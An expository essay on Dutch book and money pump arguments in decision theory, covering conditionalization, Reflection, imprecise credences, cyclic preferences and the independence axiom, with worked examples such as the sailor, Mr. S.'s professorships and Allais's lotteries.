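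Suppose a sailor is 50% confident that the barometer will fall tonight, and 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow if the barometer falls. But the sailor plans to be only 60% confident of rain after seeing it fall. Tonight the bookmaker sells the sailor three tickets, each at a price that matches the sailor's credences:

1. for $40, a ticket that pays $100 if the barometer falls and it rains;
2. for $40, a ticket that pays $80 if the barometer does not fall;
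3. for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if the barometer falls.

The sailor has spent $90. If the barometer does not fall, only the second ticket pays, and the sailor loses $10 overall. If it does fall, the third ticket pays $20, and the first now pays $100 if it rains. The sailor is now 60% confident of rain, so the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for $60. The sailor has then received $80 and again loses $10 overall, whether or not it rains.

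The first two tickets make a conditional bet on rain, which the sailor buys for $80 and sells for $60 if the barometer falls. The third ticket spreads this $20 loss so that the sailor loses money whether or not the barometer falls. In general, the loss per dollar of stake is the planned departure from the rule multiplied by the probability of the evidence, here 0.2 × 0.5. If the sailor planned to become too confident of rain instead of not confident enough, the bookmaker would reverse every bet. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that conditionalizing protects an agent from such strategies.

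The bookmaker has to set the third price tonight, and so has to know how far the sailor's credence will move. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a sailor with no fixed plan for updating gives the bookmaker no basis for setting that price. The argument therefore counts against planning to violate the rule, but it doesn't show that one must have a plan. A bookmaker could still choose the right bets by luck, as Hájek observes, but the sailor could not have foreseen that strategy.

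Whether an agent can avoid a sure loss also depends on what it could have learned instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that even people who conditionalize can lose for certain if their possible pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose someone will roll a die and tell you either that the result is at most 4 or that it is at least 3, and you conditionalize on what you are told. Your credence that the result is 3 or 4 starts at 1/3, and either announcement raises it to 1/2. You would therefore sell a $1 ticket on "3 or 4" for about 33 cents and later buy it back for 50. You can avoid this loss by conditionalizing on having heard the announcement, because you will hear exactly one of the two.

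### Should you trust your future self?

Van Fraassen used the same construction in 1984 to defend a much more controversial principle, Reflection. It requires that your current credence in a claim, given that you will have credence r in it at some later time, be r. To exploit someone who violates Reflection, the bookmaker replaces "the barometer falls" in the sailor's tickets with "your credence in rain tomorrow morning will be 60%".

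But some violations of reflection look sensible. William Talbott describes a person who ate spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. In a year they will have forgotten, and since they eat spaghetti about one day in ten, their credence will then be about 10%. Reflection requires them to be only 10% confident now, given that they will be 10% confident later. David Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will convince them, within the hour, that they can fly. Reflection requires them to think now that they will probably be able to fly.

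Several philosophers have tried to explain why this Dutch book fails without giving up the others. Christopher Hitchcock suggested that a Dutch book shows irrationality only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. A bookmaker who exploits forgetfulness may need to remember something the agent has forgotten, such as last night's dinner. This requirement doesn't help with the drug case, because the drug leaves memory intact. Christensen compared a person at two times to a married couple whose credences differ. A bookmaker could guarantee a profit from the couple even if neither spouse is irrational. But if this comparison defeats the argument for reflection, it also threatens the argument for conditionalization. Rachael Briggs proposed in 2009 that genuine incoherence leads to bets that lose in every possible world, while the bets against an agent who violates reflection lose only in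 worlds where the agent has the credences in question. Anna Mahtani replied that, under this test, some cases of mere self-doubt wrongly count as incoherence.

None of these proposals is generally accepted, but the counterexamples are hard to deny. They show that someone can be open to a sure loss even when nothing is wrong with their present beliefs. The sailor's position is worse than the spaghetti eater's, because the sailor adopts the policy that causes the loss, while the spaghetti eater only predicts forgetting.

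### Bets that are fair only one at a time

Most of these books consist of several bets, and the argument assumes that an agent who would accept each bet on its own would accept them all together. Frederic Schick challenged this "package principle" in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might risk $2 on either of two wagers but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. Bets can also interfere with each other when money isn't short. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent who has bet heavily that they will buy no more bets today, and who may therefore refuse every further bet, whatever their credences.

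One reply is to measure the stakes in utility, so that a given gain is worth the same however much the agent already has. This handles the bus fare, but it makes the argument depend on a scale of utility. Such a scale is usually constructed through a representation theorem like Ramsey's or Savage's, and Hájek points out that these theorems already derive probabilities from preferences, so the Dutch book argument adds little. Restricting the argument to bets that don't interfere with one another isn't enough either, because an agent could then be incoherent about everything else, which probabilism is also supposed to forbid.

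The apple offer avoids the problem because it involves only one trade. But it depends on the agent weighting the gamble by credences that add up to 1.3 while counting the apple in hand as 1. If the agent values keeping the apple in the same way, keeping it is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, and the agent turns down the offer.

### Prices and expected utility

Brian Hedden made a general objection of this kind in 2013. He argued that even an agent with incoherent credences should maximise expected utility, and that an agent who does so won't pay the prices required for the Dutch book. For the person with the coin, buying the heads ticket at x dollars has an expected utility of 0.6(1 − x) − 0.7x, which is positive only if the price is below about 46 cents. For the tails ticket the limit is about 54 cents. The two limits add up to exactly $1, so the bookmaker can no longer make a sure profit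 by selling both.

Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, offers two replies. One is that an agent with incoherent credences may reasonably follow either the betting rule or Hedden's rule. Its credences then permit a sure loss without requiring it, and Pettigrew counts this as enough to make them irrational. This premise is stronger than the one in the original argument, because the agent could avoid the loss without doing anything its credences forbid.

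The other reply accepts Hedden's rule and looks for a different kind of mistake. Suppose there are three possible states, and an agent has a credence of 0.7 in state 1, 0.8 in "state 1 or 2", and 0 in both "state 2 or 3" and state 3. The agent can choose between two options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

A is better in every state. But if the agent weights each distinct payoff by its credence in getting it, A is worth 0.7 × 78 = 54.6 and B is worth 0.8 × 74 = 59.2, so the agent chooses the dominated option, B. Pettigrew proves that expected utility calculated this way always favours the dominating option if and only if the agent's credences are probabilities multiplied by some constant above 0 and no greater than 1.

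To show that the constant must be 1, he returns to betting prices. Two people might both have zero credence that it will stay dry tomorrow, while one has 1% credence in rain and the other 99%. By Hedden's rule, both should pay anything up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. But surely the first may refuse to pay more than £1. If the betting rule, rather than Hedden's, is right in such cases, then someone with a credence below 1 in a logical truth, and no credence in its negation, faces the simple Dutch book described earlier.

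Pettigrew's example works because the agent groups the states differently for each option. An agent who always used a single list of credences, one for each state, would never rank B above A, even if the list added up to more or less than 1. That agent would make the same choices as someone who had first divided each credence by the total. The person with the coin would act on probabilities of about 46% and 54%. An agent can therefore keep incoherent credences and avoid dominated choices by acting as though the credences were coherent.

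### The loss as a symptom

People can usually refuse to bet, and few of us ever meet a bookmaker who is out to exploit us. The same prices can even guarantee a gain. If the bookmaker buys tickets on heads and tails for 60 and 70 cents, the seller collects $1.30 and pays out $1. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He answers it by supposing that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent agents can then guarantee a gain too, for instance by buying both tickets for 45 cents each when they value each at 50. Only incoherent agents can accept a set of such bets that is sure to lose. This restores the asymmetry between coherent and incoherent agents, but it doesn't explain why a loss that may never happen should matter.

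Ramsey's explanation was that someone whose credences broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the same options were put to them, which he thought absurd. Skyrms takes this inconsistency to be the point of the argument and the bookmaker to be a dramatic device. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails together amount to a promise of $1. The person with the coin values that promise at $1.30 when it comes as two tickets and at $1 when it comes as a banknote. This is a defect in how they evaluate things, whether or not anyone exploits it.

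On this reading, it no longer matters that people can refuse to bet, but the package principle still matters. Someone who thinks two bets can be worth less together than separately will deny that they have given the same thing two different values. The reading also fits some violations better than others. A person who is 90% confident in Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard that it has been proved breaks the rule for necessary truths. Their failing, if it is one, is that they don't know enough mathematics, and they need not have given anything two different values.

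Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, tries to remove preferences from the argument. He thinks that if you are more confident in P than in "P or Q", something is wrong with your beliefs, and it would be odd to blame your taste for bets. He says only that credences "sanction" certain bets as fair, and in later work he considers a simple agent who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. If this agent's credences sanction a set of bets that is sure to lose money, then the credences are defective, and they would be defective in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the sure loss comes from the simple agent's credences and preferences together, so we can't blame the credences alone. It concludes that Dutch books reveal a defect in how an agent evaluates its options, if rational agents use their credences to value bets in the standard way.

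### Must credences be precise?

All of this assumes that an agent assigns a single number to each claim. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers would say that the evidence doesn't support any exact degree of confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, and that a range such as 10% to 80% is more reasonable. Elga argues against them with a kind of reversed Dutch book, in which the agent passes up a sure gain.

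You know that you will be offered two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other, and that your opinion about H won't change in between.

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

If you accept both, you gain $5 whatever happens, so rejecting both is dominated across states. With a precise credence you will never reject both, because A is favourable if your credence in H is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. But if your credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%, it seems that you may reject A, since it is unfavourable at some probabilities in the range, and then reject B for the same reason.

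Someone who believes in imprecise credences needs a rule that forbids rejecting both A and B, and Elga considers several. You could bet as though your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but it would be strange for evidence that doesn't support an exact credence to support an exact price. You could narrow your range after rejecting A, but then your opinion about H would change without any new evidence about H. Or you could plan to accept B if you reject A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same possible consequences for her whether she has just rejected A or was never offered it, so it can't be irrational for her to reject B in one case and rational in the other. Defenders of planning deny that only future consequences matter, a dispute that extends well beyond imprecise credences.

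In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value, over all the probabilities in your range, is highest. The lowest expected value is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B, so you would reject either one alone. But if you have already accepted A, adding B raises your lowest expected value from −$5 to a certain $5, so you would accept B. If you look ahead, you therefore accept A to get the $5. However, the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

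Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend imprecise credences more generally, arguing that people who have them can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's argument falls short. After Elga's concession, the two bets can't show that every agent with imprecise credences will give up a sure gain. Whether an agent does so depends on the rule it uses to choose and on whether it looks ahead.

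### What Dutch books leave untouched

Even a successful Dutch book argument would constrain only credences. The pizza customer may be certain which topping is on every slice, and so have coherent credences, while still having cyclic preferences among the toppings. Exploiting that customer requires a money pump, which uses trades instead of bets. Similarly, someone can assign precise probabilities to the effects of two policies without ranking literacy against longer life.

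The argument doesn't establish independence either. It assumes that the agent values a ticket at its stake multiplied by the credence that it will pay, which is already the expected utility rule for a simple gamble with stakes valued linearly. An agent who accepts the laws of probability but dislikes risk might pay only 40 cents for a ticket on a fair coin and refuse to sell it for less than 60. We can't infer a credence of 50% from these prices, and no Dutch book shows that the agent must narrow the gap between them.

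## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

The pizza customer lost a penny by accepting each offer without considering what the waiter would offer next. A customer who knew all the offers in advance might have stopped early. A money pump counts against cyclic preferences only if it also exploits a customer with that foresight, and the first pumps did not.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S., who has a choice of three jobs. He can be a full professor on $5,000 a year, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate because the higher rank outweighs $500, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. His department head lets him exchange the assistant professorship for the associate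 one for $25, and then the associate professorship for the full one for another $25. The head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too.

### Three ways of looking ahead

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) reduces the story to three trades and one payment. Suppose Mr. S. starts with the full professorship. The head offers to swap it for the assistant professorship, then to swap the assistant professorship for the associate one, and finally to give him back the full professorship in exchange for the associate one and $25. The offers stop as soon as he refuses one. He would rather pay $25 to be a full professor than be an associate professor for free, and he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one whether or not the full one costs him $25.

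Whether he loses money depends on how he looks ahead. If he is myopic, he treats each offer as the only choice he will ever make, so he accepts all three and ends up where he started, but $25 poorer.

If he is naive, he compares all the results he could reach and sets out for an acceptable one without asking whether he will keep to the plan. He has no best result to pick, because he prefers some other result to each of them. One rule that still gives an answer rejects an option only if a rival beats both it and everything it beats. This rules out paying for the full professorship, because having it for free is better and also beats the associate professorship, the only thing the paid version beats. So he may plan to make two trades and stop as an associate professor. But when the third offer comes, he can no longer have the full professorship for free, and he would rather pay $25 for it than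 remain an associate professor.

If he is sophisticated, he uses backward induction, predicting his later choices first. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would make him a full professor who has paid $25. He would rather remain an assistant professor, so he would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore makes him an assistant professor for good, which he prefers to being a full professor. He trades once and pays nothing.

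In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz explains why a sophisticated agent avoids the pump whenever refusing the first offer ends the series. The agent correctly predicts where accepting would lead, and accepts only if it prefers that result to what it already has. It therefore can't end up with what it started with and less money.

### Pumps that work on people with foresight

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that defeats this defence. The exploiter offers the same trades in the same order over three rounds, but repeats any offer that Mr. S. refuses. Mr. S. accepts whatever he is offered in the last round, because he prefers it to what he has and no offers follow. He also accepts the earlier offers, because refusing one would only leave him one trade further back. If he refused the first, for example, he would make the next two trades and end up as an associate professor, when he would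 rather make all three and end up as a full professor who has paid $25.

Critics of backward induction, including Ken Binmore, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden, object that it requires people to trust their own rationality even after they have acted irrationally. Suppose Mr. S. expects that, if he accepted the first offer, he would blunder later and end up as an assistant professor. He should then refuse and become an associate professor. Since accepting would be a mistake, he expects to blunder only after a mistake, and he can expect this while being perfectly rational. Rabinowicz replies that in a short series an agent could dismiss a past error as a one-off, but it is hard to see why rationality would require an agent to do so.

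The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz devised, avoids the problem. Mr. S. again starts as a full professor. The head first offers to leave him alone for $25. If he refuses, the head offers him the associate professorship, and if he refuses that, the assistant professorship. Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all three leaves him a full professor for free. He reasons backwards from the last offer.

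| Offer | Result of accepting | Predicted result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Assistant | Full | Accept |
| Second | Associate | Assistant | Accept |
| First | Full, minus $25 | Associate | Accept |

He pays at once because he has foresight. A myopic Mr. S. would refuse the first two offers, accept the third and pay nothing.

Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument needn't assume anything about what Mr. S. would do after a mistake. It assumes only that he stays rational, and trusts himself to do so, at points he can reach without acting irrationally. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. If refusing the second were rational too, he would still be rational at the third and would become an assistant professor. Refusing the second offer would then mean giving up the associate professorship for something he likes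 less, which would be irrational, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means becoming an associate professor when he would rather have paid the $25, so refusing it is irrational.

*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) had already described a case that does not need the disputed assumption. In that case, backward induction leads an agent with cyclic preferences to pass up a sure gain, but not to hand over money as Mr. S. does.

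The pump works for cycles of any length, and the payment can be large. If an agent would always pay one more cent to move up a step in its cycle, however much it had already paid, a long enough series of offers makes it give up more than a million dollars at the first offer. Few people's preferences are that stable, and nobody could afford that payment on Mr. S.'s salary, but the argument needs only one small payment.

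Tom Dougherty proposed a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of three goods and makes three trades around the cycle, paying a little for the last. The agent prefers to make each trade whether or not it makes the others, but all three together leave it with the same three units and less money. The pump works only if the goods come in units and the agent's desire for another unit doesn't depend on how many it has, and jobs meet neither condition.

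### Regulating one's own choices

*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends a policy called self-regulation. Where it can, an agent that follows this policy avoids any option that might lead to a result it would not have picked from the full list at the start. Paying to keep the full professorship is such a result, so a self-regulating Mr. S. refuses the first offer and becomes an associate professor without paying.

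Gustafsson replies that the proof above still applies to the agent, since he has ended up with something he likes less than the option he refused. Ahmed answers that the agent has at least avoided exploitation. That is true, but avoiding exploitation doesn't make the agent's preferences rational.

Gustafsson also constructs a pump for self-regulating agents. Suppose Mr. S. holds a ticket that gives him an equal chance of each job. The head offers to leave him alone for $25. If he refuses, the head will wait for the draw and then offer to swap the job he gets for the one he prefers to it, for $50. If he still prefers the other job after paying $50, he will accept the swap whichever job he draws. Refusing the first offer therefore gives him an equal chance of each job and costs $50, while accepting it gives him the same chances for $25. Self-regulation can't help, because he would have picked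 neither result at the start, when he could have kept his ticket for free.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson's argument that cyclic preferences are irrational relies on five main assumptions:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
- A strict preference survives some small cost. Otherwise an agent could escape by preferring never to pay for anything.
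- Agents use backward induction, at least at points they can reach without acting irrationally.
- Decision trees are separable, so that what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what can still happen from there. People who think that an agent should stick to its earlier plans reject this.
- Preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation (preferential invulnerability).

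The money pump also works only if the outcomes can occur in the required order and the agent does not treat "paying for what I could have kept" as a different outcome from simply having paid.

One objection is that Mr. S. does nothing wrong when he pays. He can't make his later self refuse the other offers, so the free full professorship isn't really available to him, and $25 is the best deal he can get. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is reasonable given Mr. S.'s preferences. The argument is against those preferences, which are why he can't rely on himself to refuse.

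Another objection is that agents may change their preferences when they foresee a loss. This is a weak defense of cyclic preferences, because they avoid the loss only by giving those preferences up.

### If no exploiter ever appears

Richard Pettigrew objects that Mr. S. might think it very unlikely that anyone will ever make him these offers. This would be a good objection if the argument were that cyclic preferences lose him money. Gustafsson instead relies on preferential invulnerability, which he defends on the ground that there is no "rational luck".

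This supports giving the same verdict on Mr. S.'s preferences whether or not he meets the head, but it doesn't settle which verdict to give. Someone could hold that his preferences are rational in either case, and that being pumped is a misfortune that can happen to a rational person. Much of Gustafsson's argument therefore depends on the first assumption, that paying in these circumstances is irrational and not merely unfortunate.

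Davidson and colleagues also give an argument that needs no exploiter. They define a rational choice as one to which the agent prefers no alternative. If Mr. S. chooses from all three jobs at once, he will prefer another job to whichever one he takes, so he can't choose rationally. Rabinowicz replies that a preference between two options need not settle what to choose from three. He calls a cycle benign if some of its options are still worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if none are. But an agent with a benign cycle can still be pumped, because the exploiter offers only two options at a time.

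### Reasons for having cyclic preferences

People can seem to have good reasons for cyclic preferences. In an example by George Schumm, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. To this person, any two boxes differ visibly in only one colour. The second box has a nicer blue than the first, the third has a nicer green than the second, and the first has a nicer red than the third. If they prefer whichever box looks better in one colour and no worse in the others, their preferences form a cycle.

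Quinn (1990) gives the best-known case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1000, and receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. As White (2017) explains, the man can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers the higher one. But at 1000 he would give back all $10 million to have the device turned off. On the usual account, a series of rational choices foreseeably leaves him worse off, by his own preferences, than when he started. *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (Andreou, 2020) argues that the source of the puzzle has not been clearly identified.

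The upfront pump also works on him. Suppose he is at 0 and an exploiter offers to leave him there for a small fee. If he refuses, the exploiter will offer him setting 1000 and the money that comes with it, then 999, and so on down to 1. He would accept 1 rather than stay at 0, so he would accept 2 rather than wait for 1, and so on up to 1000. He therefore pays the fee to avoid ending up at 1000.

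The 2010 chapter *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* argues, against the money pump argument, that it isn't irrational to have intransitive preferences or to choose on the basis of them.

One reply is that the man is wrong to treat adjacent settings on the dial as equally painful. If every setting felt exactly like the next, setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1000. Gustafsson adds that people can detect some differences indirectly. Two settings may feel the same when compared with each other, even though only one of them feels different from a third. The man therefore has reason to doubt at least one of his thousand preferences for turning the dial, though this doesn't identify which one.

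Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" is not transitive. One kind of example starts with a year of agony, replaces it with a slightly milder pain that lasts far longer, and repeats this step until only a mild ache remains. Each step seems to make things worse, yet many people think that the mild ache, however long it lasts, is better than the year of agony. If all these judgments are right, someone who judged every pair correctly would have cyclic preferences. Opponents reply that we can't properly imagine such long periods and so underestimate how bad the ache would be. A money pump can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't identify which comparison is mistaken.

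Rabinowicz, who found the first money pump that works against agents with foresight, doubts that being exploitable proves irrationality. He thinks we should judge preferences by their grounds as well as their consequences. Someone who expects to be brainwashed, for example, can reasonably violate Reflection, even though this also leaves them open to a sure loss. He also extends Christensen's comparison with a married couple from credences to preferences. Suppose a couple own a piano. The wife prefers a boat to the piano and the piano to a car, while the husband prefers a car to a boat. An exploiter can charge her a little to swap the piano for a boat, him to swap the boat for a car, and her to swap the car for the piano, although neither has cyclic preferences.

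Gustafsson replies to a similar comparison that the people in it want different things, while Mr. S. has the same preferences throughout. This difference does seem to matter. If the husband and wife shared a single acyclic ranking, the exploiter could not lead them in a circle, but two people who both had Mr. S.'s preferences would be as exploitable as he is. The preferences are therefore the source of the loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open in their joint paper whether this makes the preferences irrational.

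### From cycles to transitivity

Ruling out cycles of strict preference doesn't establish transitivity, because a violation can involve indifference. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, and so is indifferent within each pair. Transitivity then requires indifference between one lump and three, but the drinker can taste that difference and prefers three.

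Davidson and colleagues point out that such a person would exchange the better option for the worse through a series of equal swaps. But an indifferent person may also refuse a swap, so nothing forces the loss. Gustafsson therefore uses small costs to turn the indifferences into strict preferences. Suppose one lump is free, two cost a penny and three cost twopence. If the drinker likes three lumps enough, then:

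- three lumps for twopence are better than one for free;
- one lump for free is better than two for a penny, since they taste the same;
- two lumps for a penny are better than three for twopence, for the same reason.

This is a strict cycle, and the upfront pump applies.

The argument assumes that any extra cost breaks a tie, and this assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent if Boston cost a dollar more. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, so his argument against gaps would apply to it.

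His other route uses gambles instead of costs. Suppose the number of lumps depends on tomorrow's weather:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gamble 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 if the weather is dry and equally good otherwise. Likewise, gamble 2 is better than gamble 3 if it snows, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 if it rains. If the drinker prefers a gamble that is better in one state and at least as good in the rest, his preferences again form a strict cycle. This argument avoids assuming part of transitivity, but Gustafsson acknowledges that it may assume part of independence, and he later uses transitivity to help defend independence.

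Both routes to full transitivity rely on completeness. Someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, violates transitivity if they don't find X at least as good as Z. Given completeness, they must then strictly prefer Z to X, so the arguments above apply. Without completeness, they may instead have a preferential gap between X and Z, in which case there is no cycle to exploit.

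Even without completeness, the same methods show that no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict one may lead back to its starting point. This condition is weaker than transitivity, since an agent with preferential gaps can satisfy it and still have intransitive preferences.

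## The independence axiom and choices made in stages

Someone whose preferences contain no cycle can still violate the independence axiom, which requires them to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. Many people violate it knowingly and see nothing wrong with that. Coherence arguments use gambles that unfold in stages, with choices along the way, to show that people lose by violating independence.

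### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets at random. You choose between lotteries 1 and 2, and separately between lotteries 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Lottery 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

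Gustafsson notes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* (2020) that Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

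No utility function fits both preferences. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M. Preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These choices contradict each other under the independence axiom, however much or little the person values the extra money. Within each pair of lotteries, tickets 12–100 pay the same amount, and the two pairs differ only in what that amount is. Many people violate the axiom in a similar way when they bet on Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds coloured balls in partly unknown proportions.

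### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that Allais's preferences can be rational. In her theory, an agent has probabilities, utilities and also a function r that determines how much weight it gives to a chance of doing better. List the outcomes of a prospect from worst to best as o₁, …, oₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting oᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of the prospect is

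REU(X) = u(o₁) + r(p₂)[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)].

The agent starts from the worst outcome, since it will get at least that, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by its weight. The function r increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4, so the agent is cautious. Economists had already used formulas of this kind to describe how people choose, but Buchak defends hers as an account of rational choice.

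Suppose r(p) = p², and the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M are 0, 1 and 2. The four lotteries then score as follows:

- Lottery 1: 1
- Lottery 2: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- Lottery 3: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Lottery 4: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

This is Allais's pattern. Reducing the chance of winning at least $1M from 100% to 99% lowers the gamble's value to the agent by 0.0199, but reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers the value by only 0.0021. In both cases the 10% chance of a further $4M adds 0.01, which is less than the first loss but more than the second.

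In a single choice, this agent never picks a stochastically dominated prospect. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some level. Because r is increasing, the dominating prospect always scores higher. Exploiting the agent therefore requires more than one choice.

### The two-penny switch

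*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a trap for someone who prefers $1M for certain to a 90% chance of $5M, but prefers a 45% chance of $5M to a 50% chance of $1M. The second choice is the first with both probabilities halved.

A person has a switch set to A, and in one minute someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the person gets nothing. If it lands tails, they get $1M with the switch at A or a 90% chance of $5M with the switch at B. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1M and B gives a 45% chance of $5M, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, A gives $1M for certain, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A dominates this plan across states, since it saves one penny if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

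The essay suggests asking whether the extra $4M would improve your life at least one-ninth as much as the first $1M. If so, you should go for the $5M in both choices, and otherwise in neither.

But the trap works only on people who don't look ahead. Someone with foresight knows that they would move the switch back after tails, so the first penny would buy them nothing, and they keep it. They still don't get what they wanted at the start, which was to set the switch to B and leave it there. They can't rely on themselves to do that, so they would pay someone to glue the switch in place.

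The switch doesn't exploit the agent with r(p) = p², even if the agent lacks foresight, because halving both probabilities divides both of its scores by four and leaves its ranking the same. A different arrangement can exploit the agent's wish to control its own later choices.

### Paying to avoid an offer

Suppose this agent holds $1M for certain. It knows that someone will draw one of the 100 tickets and, if the number is 11 or lower, will offer to swap the $1M for a 10/11 chance of $5M. Before the draw, the agent can pay a penny to prevent the offer.

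If the offer came, the agent would accept it, because the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.653 and the $1M scores 1. Leaving the offer open therefore gives the agent a 10% chance of $5M, an 89% chance of $1M and a 1% chance of nothing, which is lottery 2.

| Plan | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the penny | $1M less a penny, for certain | Just under 1 |
| Leave the offer open and accept it | Lottery 2 | 0.9901 |
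| Leave the offer open and decline it | $1M for certain | 1 |

The agent likes the last plan best but knows it would not follow through, so it pays the penny. Whichever ticket comes up, the agent has a penny less than if it had left the offer open and then declined it. If its utility rises linearly between $0 and $1M, it would pay up to $9,900 instead of a penny.

Gustafsson gives the general form of the pump, adapting a decision tree by the economist Peter Hammond. It works against anyone who prefers A to B but prefers a chance p of B (and otherwise C) to the same chance of A (and otherwise C). In the example, A is the gamble for $5M, B and C are both $1M, and p is 0.11.

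The agent will also regret paying the penny whatever happens. If the draw would have brought the offer, the agent will wish it had the gamble, and if not, it will wish it had kept the penny. Pruss (2023), in *Independence axiom*, derives independence from a principle against such regret, a weak dominance principle and some more technical axioms. He calls the argument "fairly convincing" but still believes independence is false.

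### How much independence the pumps establish

The example needs an agent who prefers the gamble to the $1M. Someone with Allais's preferences might instead prefer the $1M, and a similar pump then works with lotteries 3 and 4. If they are exactly indifferent between the two, neither pump works.

To cover this case, Gustafsson generalises an argument that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you hold lottery 2 and can pay a penny to exchange it for lottery 1. If it lands tails, you hold lottery 3 and can pay a penny to exchange it for lottery 4. With Allais's preferences, you make the exchange in either case. Before the toss, this plan gives you a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing, minus the penny. Declining both exchanges would give you the same chances for free. Foresight doesn't help, because each exchange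 is the last choice you face. Gustafsson also constructs a version with an opening offer, in which you end up worse off in every state.

These pumps still don't establish the independence axiom in the form the representation theorem needs. The pump for avoiding an offer shows only that someone who prefers A to B must not prefer the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. The axiom also forbids indifference between the two mixtures, but an indifferent agent has no reason to pay.

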